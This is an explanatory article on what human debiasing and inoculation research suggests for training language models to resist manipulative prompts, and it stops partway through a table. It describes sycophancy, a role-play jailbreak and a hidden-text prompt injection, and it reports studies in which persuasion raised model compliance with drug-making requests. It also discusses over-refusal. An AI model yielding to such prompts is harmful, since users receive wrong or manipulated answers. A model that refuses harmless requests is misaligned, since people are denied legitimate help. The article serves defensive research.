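# Lessons from human debiasing research for training language models to resist manipulative prompts

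## Debiasing people and training models to resist manipulation: the basics

Debiasing is any intervention that aims to reduce a systematic error in a person's judgement. Psychologists have worked on it since the 1970s, using warnings, lessons, feedback and, more recently, video games and short films. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now face a problem that looks similar. A language model produces text in response to a prompt, which is the text a user or another program gives it, and some prompts use pressure, framing or disguise to lead it to a wrong or harmful answer. Developers try to fix this with further training. The human research is useful to them partly because so many of its results were disappointing. People often improved on the exercises but then failed on new problems.

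### Cognitive bias and debiasing

*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes cognitive biases as systematic, common tendencies that distort decisions and can make their outcomes inaccurate or suboptimal. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many people or decisions, but a systematic bias pushes most people the same way, so an outsider can predict it and, in principle, correct for it.

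Anchoring is a well-known example. *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

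Later work complicates this case. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 2,601 results, found a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. But the evidence suggested that the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had incentives. In a second demonstration, without a wheel, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

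The same report compares such errors to misjudging distance. A sharply visible hilltop looks nearer than it is, even to someone who knows that clear air has this effect. But that person can still allow for the error when deciding whether to climb. Debiasing usually aims at this kind of correction. The first impression can stay the same as long as the person recognises the situation and corrects the answer.

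Baruch Fischhoff gave the field its usual list of methods in 1982. Fischhoff's chapter *Debiasing* likens the work to destructive testing in engineering, where one pushes a design past its limits to learn where it breaks. Here the thing under test is the bias, and when it breaks, judgement improves. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, list Fischhoff's four strategies, which form a rough ladder of effort. Applied to anchoring, they would look like this:

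1. Warn people about the bias: a number you have just seen can distort your estimate.
2. Explain the direction of the error: your estimate will probably land too close to that number.
3. Give feedback: after each estimate, show the person the true figure and how far the anchor pulled them.
4. Train extensively, with coaching, over many problems.

The second strategy adds the direction of the bias to the first strategy's warning. Without it, someone who knows that a number may distort an estimate does not know which way to correct, and may correct the wrong way. Feedback adds information about the person's own errors, and extended training adds practice at noticing when to correct. Modern training games combine all four strategies. In the game that Sellier and colleagues used, players search for a missing neighbour and make decisions that invite bias, then receive definitions, personal feedback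 and practice problems. Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that checked whether the benefits of training remained after two weeks or more, and only one of those tested whether they transferred to a different setting.

Some debiasing methods don't involve training. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on another of Fischhoff's distinctions, between biases blamed on the person and biases blamed on the task. The remedy for the first kind is training, knowledge or tools. For the second, one can change how the problem is presented, for instance by having people write down an estimate before they see anyone else's number. Developers have a comparable choice between changing a model and changing the software around it.

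### Psychological inoculation

Psychological inoculation prepares people for manipulation before they meet it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea around 1960 by analogy with vaccines. People rarely hear challenges to beliefs that their whole society shares, so they hold these beliefs confidently but defend them badly. Exposure to a weakened attack should stimulate their defences. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on health beliefs that students took for granted, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the first inoculation experiment with 679 participants and again found that inoculation protected beliefs better than supporting arguments or no treatment. *Using Psychological Science to Understand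 and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts of a present-day inoculation: a warning that someone may try to mislead you, and a refutation in advance. Many newer versions target manipulation techniques instead of single claims. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made 90-second videos about five techniques: emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. The game Bad News teaches six common strategies by casting the player as a producer of misinformation, as described in the review *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*. The effects of inoculation fade without reminders, and *Limited effectiveness of psychological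 inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (2025) calls the evidence from real-world settings surprisingly limited.

### Manipulative prompts

A manipulative prompt moves a model away from its proper answer through pressure, framing or disguise rather than relevant reasons. Three harmless examples show how much these prompts can vary.

A user asks a model for the capital of Australia and adds, "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney." The model answers "Sydney", although it answers "Canberra" when asked the question alone. This is sycophancy, which means giving the answer the user seems to want instead of the one the model would otherwise give.

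A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model fulfil a request it would normally refuse. For example, suppose a school's tutoring assistant declines to write pupils' essays for them. A pupil asks it to play a novelist whose young hero is writing an essay on the homework topic, and to include the hero's essay in full. The assistant complies. Serious jailbreaks have the same structure but involve dangerous requests.

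Prompt injection is an attempt to take over a model's task through instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. For example, a user asks for a summary of a restaurant's web page. The page contains a line, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to call the restaurant the best in town. The model does so in its summary, and the user, who has done nothing wrong, may never notice.

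Terminology varies between fields. The US standards institute NIST publishes a reference taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's description, it covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the indirect kind, in which the instruction arrives through outside material, as with the restaurant page.

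Each of the three examples resembles a legitimate prompt. If a user correctly replies to a calculation with "you dropped a minus sign in the second line", the model should change its answer, because the user has given a relevant reason to think it is wrong. "I'm pretty sure" gives almost no reason to change an answer about a capital city. Role-play is harmless in most fiction, and many documents contain instructions that the user does want the model to follow, such as a form that explains how to fill it in. Whether a prompt is manipulative therefore depends on what the proper answer was and whether the added text gave a good reason to depart from it, which the wording and format alone can't settle.

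Some cases stay unclear even then. A user who claims to be a pharmacist has offered a relevant reason if the claim is true, but the model usually cannot check whether it is. A message can also be true and still be manipulative. Van der Linden and colleagues discuss a newspaper headline about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was technically accurate, but it implied that the vaccine had caused the death, and there was no evidence of that at the time.

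Resistance isn't always good, because it can also protect mistaken beliefs. One of the beliefs McGuire tried to protect was that everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early. Doctors no longer recommend this, so by today's standards, an inoculated student who held firm was defending an error. A model trained to stand its ground can fail in the same way, by keeping a wrong answer after a user has shown why it is wrong.

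### How developers change a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. This sets its parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Developers can then change these parameters through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples they choose. Fine-tuning that aims to make the model decline harmful requests and keep to its guidelines is usually called safety fine-tuning. A warning in the instructions at the start of a conversation, by contrast, doesn't change the parameters.

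In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt and a good response. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce that response, one word or word fragment at a time. To reduce sycophancy, a developer might collect questions with a misleading hint attached and pair each one with the correct answer. The method is simple, but the model learns by imitating good responses, and the examples don't explicitly identify which errors to avoid.

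Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and one worse. For the Australian question, the pair might be "Canberra" and "Sydney". Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model. Some methods train on the pairs directly. Others, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, first train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward. The weak point is the marking. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* points out that human judgements vary and contain errors. Some of those errors will be systematic. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, preference optimisation will make the model more sycophantic.

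Adversarial training is training on inputs chosen because they make the model fail. It is a way of choosing examples, so a developer can combine it with either of the methods above. The standard objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{a\in A} L\big(\theta;\,a(x),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *x* for an ordinary prompt and *y* for its proper answer, with the pairs drawn from a data set *D*. *A* is a set of attacks, each of which turns *x* into a manipulated version *a*(*x*). *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less likely to give the proper answer. The inner part of the formula searches for the attack that raises the loss most on each prompt. The outer part adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of these worst-case losses.

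In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, loss can be measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Canberra". With invented numbers, that probability might be 0.9 under a mild hint, 0.5 under an insistent one and 0.1 when the user claims to be a geography teacher, which gives losses of about 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3. The developer trains the model on the third prompt because the model does worst on it. After the update, the developer searches again for the prompt with the highest loss, which may now be a different one.

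The set *A* is hard to cover because nobody can search through every possible prompt. Developers instead work with attacks that people have written or that other programs have generated. The worst attack they find may be much milder than the worst one that exists, so a low loss on known attacks doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones. The answer *y* also has to be right for each case. If every role-play in the training set ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse role-play. This is one way a model can develop over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

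### Resistance to attacks outside the training set

Models have become better at resisting known attacks. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that methods for training this resistance kept improving that year and that prompt injections succeeded less often. Yet Help Net Security puts the success rate at about 50% when an attacker gets ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a defence that stops about 93% of single attempts would still fail half the time against an attacker who tries ten times.

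Early research on people found that resistance to one set of arguments may not extend to new ones. In McGuire's 1961 experiment, students rated their agreement with each health belief on a 15-point scale. The average was 12.44 when nobody attacked the belief and 9.94 after an attack with no defence. Students who had first read a refutation of the same arguments stayed at 12.16. When the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no defence. However, earlier studies that McGuire cites had found some protection against new arguments, though less than against the refuted ones. In the 1961 experiment, adding arguments in favour of the belief to the refutation raised the average after new attacks to about 11.2.

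A developer can always increase a model's resistance to manipulation by making it refuse more and concede less, but users need a model that helps with ordinary requests and changes its answer when they show it a real mistake. The question is which training makes a model resist manipulation it has never seen without making it useless or stubborn.

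## Deciding whether a finding about people applies to a model

Psychologists were studying resistance to manipulation long before language models existed, and a developer could simply borrow their conclusions. But some of those conclusions are doubtful even for people, and others depend on things that people have and models lack. Three questions help to sort them:

1. How good is the human evidence? Other researchers should have repeated the finding, and the effect should be large enough to matter outside the laboratory.
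2. Does the explanation rest on something that models share? A remedy that works by giving tired people a rest has nothing to act on in a model.
3. Does an experiment on models show the same pattern?

A good experiment on the model itself should usually outweigh the other two considerations. But nobody can test every remedy on every model, and findings about people help researchers choose which tests to run first.

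### How good the human evidence is

Some famous findings about people are weak. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of "virtually zero" for choice overload, the widely known idea that too much choice makes shoppers give up or regret what they buy. *Human Biases and Remedies in AI Safety and Alignment Contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) notes that some findings on social priming, the idea that social cues change behaviour without people noticing, also failed to replicate. The classic biases of judgement have held up better. According to *CogBias* (2026), large replication projects have mostly supported the original findings, although expertise, motivation and task format all make a difference.

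A bias can be real while the remedy for it is weak, so each needs its own evidence. Roy-Stang and Davies describe research on retirement planning and insurance in which people tended to follow the majority, and a warning about this tendency did not reduce it.

### Human-like bias in models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 decision scenarios, filled each one with 25 different sets of details, and phrased each version at five levels of specificity. In one scenario, a user who has just heard of a plane crash asks whether to fly. Across more than 2.8 million responses, the share of answers that fitted the bias ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen 2.5. The results also varied by bias. GPT-4.1 almost never showed confirmation bias, the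 tendency to favour what one already believes, but it gave the biased answer in 47% of the representativeness questions, which invite stereotyped guesses such as identifying the photographer by his clothes.

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own. A model that chose at random would also give some biased answers, so the smallest models may partly have been guessing. The scores also don't show what a model would have answered without the misleading cue. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes that comparison in its test of status quo bias. A model chose among four student applicants, with or without a line stating that it had already worked with one of them. The difference between its choices in the two versions measures the effect of the line.

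More recent models reproduce only part of the human pattern. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared models with a human sample on 16 bias experiments. The sunk-cost effect, in which people often continue with a project because they have already paid for it, was reversed in all but one of the models. None of the DeepSeek models showed the framing effect, in which people take different risks depending on whether a choice mentions gains or losses. A developer who finds anchoring in a model therefore can't assume that the model has the other biases.

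### Social pressure

Social pressure is closer to the manipulation that developers worry about. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had described in people. They asked three reasoning models for help with making regulated drugs, and matched each persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Getting the model to agree to a milder request first had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Appeals to liking, such as praise, raised it from 19% to 26%. The researchers chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help make, so the effect may be smaller for requests that models nearly always refuse.

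Models also conform to majorities, as people do, but adding a single dissenter, which greatly reduces conformity in people, made almost no difference on average in a test of twelve models. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about 32% of the time, but only about 5.5% of the time when one other person dissented. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, confirmed that leading models conform to a manufactured consensus. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested the effect of a dissenter and found that average conformity was 13.3% without one and 14.1% with one. With a dissenter, five small and medium models conformed more, while the four largest conformed less, by at most 3.5 percentage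 points.

In an older experiment, people followed misleading instructions that some models tended to ignore. For *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) showed people and four models pairs of sentences normally used to test whether a reader can tell that the first sentence implies the second. The misleading instructions asked a different question, such as whether the sentences had many words in common, and the researchers picked pairs for which the two questions had opposite answers. People answered the question in the instructions, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to answer the usual one. GPT-4 behaved more like people, though inconsistently.

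Following the "misleading" instruction was correct, so the models that ignored it were failing at the task, although a test that only counted unchanged answers would have scored them as resistant. All four models are now several generations old, and GPT-4's results already suggested that the gap might close. The more lasting lesson is that people can also do well when the instruction is irrelevant. Earlier researchers had assumed that people would do badly in this case, and had criticised models for doing well. When Webson and colleagues replaced the instruction with a remark about Middle English, people still did the usual task with 79% accuracy, within the models' range of 67% to 83%.

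### Same behaviour, different cause

Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a remedy has to address the actual cause. Meincke and colleagues think that models learn social habits from their training text, which contains many examples of people deferring to experts and returning favours. Fine-tuning may then reinforce these habits, because human raters reward polite and cooperative answers.

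In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) found signs of shallow copying. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they said that people had preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. That choice is not evidence that people prefer Tenits as a currency, since 12 is more than 11, yet the models then favoured Tenits. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Those that read about strong loss aversion then showed more of it themselves, even though the research described it as a bias.

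If this holds generally, it is a problem for Fischhoff's strategy of explaining a bias and its direction. The explanation is meant to help people correct the bias, but a model may copy the bias instead. However, the loss-aversion experiment is weak evidence for this, because the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, and the models may just have been following it.

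### Differences between people and models

People forget their training, and inoculation against manipulation fades without reminders. A model's parameters stay the same until someone changes them, so the human results on fading are a poor guide to whether a model will stay resistant over time. Further fine-tuning is a greater danger to that resistance. Warnings given in conversation, however, usually have to be repeated each time, because a model usually starts each conversation with no memory of the last one. The developer can easily automate this.

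Psychologists think many biases arise because people answer intuitively and don't make the effort to check. Paying people for accuracy or telling them to slow down is meant to make them check. A model doesn't get tired and has no use for money, so we can learn little about it from human results on incentives. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) offers some preliminary support, since models told to act like humans mostly failed to reproduce how mental load changes people's biases. The nearest thing to effort in a model is the reasoning it does before answering, and this helps only somewhat. Knipper and colleagues found that models trained to reason resisted framing better than others of similar size, but saw no comparable gain on the other biases. Persuasion still worked on the reasoning models that Meincke and colleagues tested.

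People have a self-image to protect. They tend to underestimate how much a bias affects them, which is one reason debiasing programmes often begin by showing people their own mistakes. A model may not need this step. But models do stick to earlier answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were too confident in answers they had already given, and also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. So the finding that people stick to earlier commitments is still useful for models, whatever the cause is in models.

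Debiasing courses for people usually last minutes or hours, while a developer can train a model on many thousands of examples. A short course that fails in people may have given them too little practice, so the same content might still work for a model. But the tendency to improve only on familiar problems is more worrying in a model, because long practice on one set of examples gives it more chances to learn the quirks of that set. Feedback can have this effect even on people. In a small pilot study by Webson and colleagues, one participant was told to judge paraphrases but received feedback based on the implication task. Within 32 questions, the participant had worked out what the feedback rewarded and was doing that instead.

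A psychologist can teach people to correct a first impression but can't change the impression directly. Developers can change the parameters that produce a model's first answer, and they can also look inside the model for the source of a bias. *CogBias* investigates whether biases correspond to identifiable patterns in a model's internal activity. The psychologist's limit may therefore not apply to models, though developers would still have to check that a change also removed the bias in new situations.

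Developers can also ask a model the same question again without the manipulation. A person would remember the first answer, so psychologists often have to compare separate groups. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement, something they say is impossible with human participants. This makes one human remedy more promising for models. Writing down an estimate first protects people from anchoring only if they remember to do it, but software can get a model's independent answer every time. Consistency training uses the same idea. It trains a model to respond to a prompt with added manipulative text as it does to the prompt alone. The independent answer may be wrong, though, and the added text sometimes contains a good reason to change it.

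Finally, someone who fails to manipulate a model can start again with an identical copy that remembers nothing, unless the provider notices and blocks the account. A con artist who fails with one person has to find another, or at least overcome the suspicion the first attempt caused. Even an unchanged prompt may work on a later attempt, because models choose their words partly at random. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used this randomness by asking a single question many times and comparing the spread of answers with and without social pressure.

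Repeated attempts make modest average improvements much less valuable. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose training halves the chance that a single manipulative prompt succeeds, from 10% to 5%. That would be an impressive result in a psychology experiment, but an attacker with 50 independent attempts would still succeed about 92% of the time, compared with more than 99% before.

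### How far to rely on psychology

Meincke and colleagues are optimistic about applying human research to models. They argue that social scientists have spent more than a century studying the pressures that now work on models, and that developers need this knowledge to defend against them. Hills expects methods for debiasing people to outlast any particular model. In Hills's view, a model often has the information it needs to spot its own error, and the right question brings it out. Hills's evidence consists of demonstrations with a few prompts and no control condition, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often.

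Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, are more sceptical. When they reworded questions slightly but in ways that greatly changed the meaning, models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model fine-tuned on human responses from psychology experiments. They recommend checking models against human responses in every new application. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) repeats a warning against "GPTology", the uncritical use of models in psychology, but also lists cases where models match people well.

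Schröder and colleagues object to using models as stand-ins for human participants. Their objection doesn't apply to a developer who takes ideas from psychology and tests them on models, but their results are a reason not to skip the tests.

Roy-Stang and Davies don't need to decide whether findings about people apply to a model, because their remedies are for the people who develop, regulate and form opinions about AI. For example, developers may overestimate how predictable their systems are, an instance of the illusion of control. To reduce herding, the authors suggest that reviewers of safety proposals write their own criticism before seeing other people's. Someone assessing a new training method could do the same, although Roy-Stang and Davies say such procedures still need testing in this setting.

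### An example: asking for too much first

In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for something smaller. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reviews the human research and tests the technique on nine models, so it can be used to work through all three questions.

There is good evidence that people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one, but the effect is small. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the smaller one. A preregistered replication in 2021 found the effect again, but the average correlation in meta-analyses is only about 0.07 to 0.15. The technique works best when the same person makes both requests without a delay and for a good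 cause, and it can backfire if the first request is excessive.

After five decades, psychologists still disagree about why people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. People may feel they should return a concession, feel guilty about refusing, or find the second request small by comparison. Models could have learned from their training text to return concessions, but it is much less clear that anything like guilt applies to them. A developer couldn't yet predict with any confidence whether a model would show the same effect.

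For the main experiment, Jordan used models to help write 60 questions from a human-designed template. Each question was the smaller request, for one negative opinion about a type of institution. The larger request was for a full ranking, a declaration that the ranking was objectively correct, and an insult to anyone who disagreed. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model answered the smaller request.

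| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

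The technique worked on four of Anthropic's models and backfired on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. A harmless opening question lowered compliance on every model, so a tester who used that as the baseline would have overestimated the technique's effect. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline with no earlier text in the conversation.

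All nine models showed one part of the human pattern. They complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing something unrelated, although for some models the difference was tiny. But when Jordan tried six of the models on requests they had refused in public benchmarks, none became significantly more compliant, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

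A developer who wants to prevent harmful compliance therefore has little reason to fill a training set with door-in-the-face attacks, at least for these models. Doing so could even make them less helpful, because a user who asks for less after a refusal may only be accepting an alternative the model offered. When Opus 5 refused the larger request, it offered an alternative 90.1% of the time.

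## Measuring judgement separately from suspicion

A test that counts only the manipulations a model resists will give a perfect score to a model that refuses every request. Similarly, a psychology experiment that shows people only false headlines will give a perfect score to anyone who calls everything false. A useful test therefore also needs cases that the model or person should accept, and a scoring method that doesn't reward blanket suspicion. Psychologists take their scoring method from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s to describe how well a receiver distinguishes a signal from noise.

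### Discrimination and the response criterion

Suppose a person reads 100 false headlines and 100 true ones, and rejects some of each as false. Rejecting a false headline is a hit, and rejecting a true one is a false alarm. Signal detection theory assumes that each headline leaves the reader with an impression of how false it is. False headlines seem more false on average, but impressions vary, so the two groups overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and rejects every headline that seems more false than that.

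In the simplest version, the impressions in each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. Take one standard deviation as the unit. Put the centre of the true headlines at 0, the centre of the false headlines at *d′*, and the cut-off at *k*. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The false alarm rate *F* is the share of the true-headline curve above the cut-off, which gives *z*(*F*) = −*k*. The hit rate *H* is the share of the false-headline curve above the cut-off, which gives *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *k*. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

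$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

This is discrimination, the distance between the two curves. It shows how well the reader tells the two kinds of headline apart, wherever the cut-off lies. The response criterion is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves:

$$c = k - \frac{d'}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

A *c* of 0 means the reader leans neither way. Since rejection is the positive response here, a negative *c* means the reader leans towards rejecting things, and a positive *c* means the reader leans towards accepting them.

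The table shows an invented reader before a course on misinformation, and the results that two different courses might produce.

| | False headlines rejected | True headlines rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| After course A | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| After course B | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Both courses raise the detection of false headlines from 60% to 80%. But course A only made the reader more suspicious, while course B improved the reader's judgement. A reader who rejected all 200 headlines would have a *d′* of 0. (Strictly, *z* is infinite at 100%, so analysts add a small correction to the counts first.)

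A larger rise in rejections of false items than of true ones doesn't show that judgement has improved. Suppose a reader with a *d′* of 2 rejects 50% of false headlines and 2% of true ones. If this reader lowers the cut-off for rejection by one standard deviation, the figures become 84% and 16%. Rejections of false headlines have risen by 34 points and rejections of true ones by only 14, but *d′* is still 2.

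*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) gives an example from police line-ups. In 2012, Mickes and colleagues measured discrimination on its own and found that witnesses did better when they saw everyone in the line-up together. Researchers had long believed that witnesses identify culprits more accurately when they see people one at a time, because this reduced wrong identifications more than right ones.

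If one curve is wider than the other, *d′* changes when the cut-off moves, even though the reader's judgement hasn't. Researchers can avoid this problem when people answer on a rating scale, such as 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). They treat each point on the scale in turn as the cut-off, work out the two rates, and plot one against the other. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 0.5 for someone who is guessing and 1 for someone who rates every true item above every false one.

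### Inoculation games and suspicion

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suspected that research on inoculation games had confused suspicion with judgement. They looked at Bad News, a game in which players spread misinformation, and Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Researchers had usually asked people to rate news items before and after playing, and reported that players trusted the false items less afterwards. Some had also collected ratings of true items but left them out of the main analysis or the paper.

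The reanalysis covered five studies with 17,867 participants. Among people who played one of the games, discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations. But it also improved by 0.09 among control participants, who had played Tetris or nothing, and the difference of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. The leaning towards "false" grew by 0.57 standard deviations among players and 0.16 among controls, a statistically significant difference of 0.41. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 either way for the discrimination estimate, so the games may improve judgement a little.

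The largest of the five studies did show better discrimination, with AUC rising from 0.88 before the game to 0.91 after it. But its 13,564 players rated only five items. The two true items came from major news events that players already believed almost completely, and the three false items were ambiguous ones that the researchers had made up. Greater suspicion had little effect on items that players were sure about, so it mostly lowered the ratings of the false items.

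The extra suspicion has two possible explanations. Players may see the same evidence as before but need more of it before they believe something. Or everything may seem less true to them, perhaps because they now notice emotional language and polarisation, which also appear in reputable newspapers. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that the ratings would be the same under either explanation, so we can't tell from these data which is right.

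The tests themselves may also have encouraged suspicion. Participants in one study saw 18 false items and only 3 true ones, and people who notice such an imbalance learn that "false" is usually the right answer. This could explain why some control participants became more suspicious. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Go Viral! study used equal numbers of true and false items and its players still became more suspicious.

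In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students each ran their own version of an earlier Bad News experiment, with 353 participants in total. Each team used 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Among people who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. Players did not get better at telling true tweets from false ones, and the data were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on this ability than if it had one.

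One of the four teams found a larger drop for false tweets than for true ones. Graham and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference if the game had left belief in true tweets unchanged, so they can't show that the two drops were equal. But all four teams found a clear drop in belief in true tweets, and it was larger for tweets that people had first rated as true than for tweets they had been unsure about.

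The main exception was Iyengar, Gupta and Priya's study of 1,002 people recruited through Indian universities. Discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations, even when Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the data. However, the study had no control group, and everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tested this in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, using a preregistered plan and 150 participants of Indian nationality. They used the same headlines but swapped the two sets for about half of the participants. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. A sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed an effect as large as the original one.

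It is still unclear why the original study found an improvement. If the second set of headlines had been easier, the participants who saw the sets in the original order should have improved as well, but they became more suspicious instead. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited people online, and the headlines were older by then, so either difference may have mattered.

Other evidence is more favourable to inoculation. Seabrooke and colleagues discuss a 2023 meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, which found that inoculation improves discernment (discrimination between true and false information), but the meta-analysis included many methods besides games. They also cite a study without a control group, in which the average AUC of 516 Swedish pupils rose from 0.87 to 0.91 after they played Bad News. Seabrooke and colleagues consider this effect negligible. The evidence that Bad News on its own makes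 people more suspicious is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves their judgement, though this may not be true of every form of inoculation.

### Feedback that includes real news

Bad News gives players plenty of practice with misinformation but almost none in recognising reliable news. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) followed the game with a short exercise in which people judged both reliable and misleading headlines and learned whether they were right. The team, which included creators of the games, ran six experiments.

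In the first study, 191 people played Bad News and then rated nine false items and three real ones. Half received feedback on each rating and the name of any manipulation technique in the item. A week later, everyone rated the items they had seen before the game. Those who had received feedback trusted false items 0.56 standard deviations less, and real items 1.03 standard deviations more, than those who had not.

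The second experiment compared the game alone with the game plus one of three kinds of feedback. All three increased trust in real news a week later. Telling people only whether they were right also reduced their trust in misinformation, but this reduction was no longer clear when the feedback included information about manipulation techniques. Leder and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have distracted people, or led them to guess the technique instead of judging the item. The most effective feedback showed people an ideal rating of 1 or 7, but the researchers consider it impractical because it rewards black-and-white thinking.

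The remaining experiments took place inside the public versions of Bad News and Harmony Square, a similar game about a disinformation campaign in a small community. If players wrongly called a real headline misleading, the game warned them against too much scepticism. The table shows how average ratings on the 7-point scale changed after playing, for the two experiments that compared versions with and without feedback.

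| Game | Feedback | Change for false items | Change for real items | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
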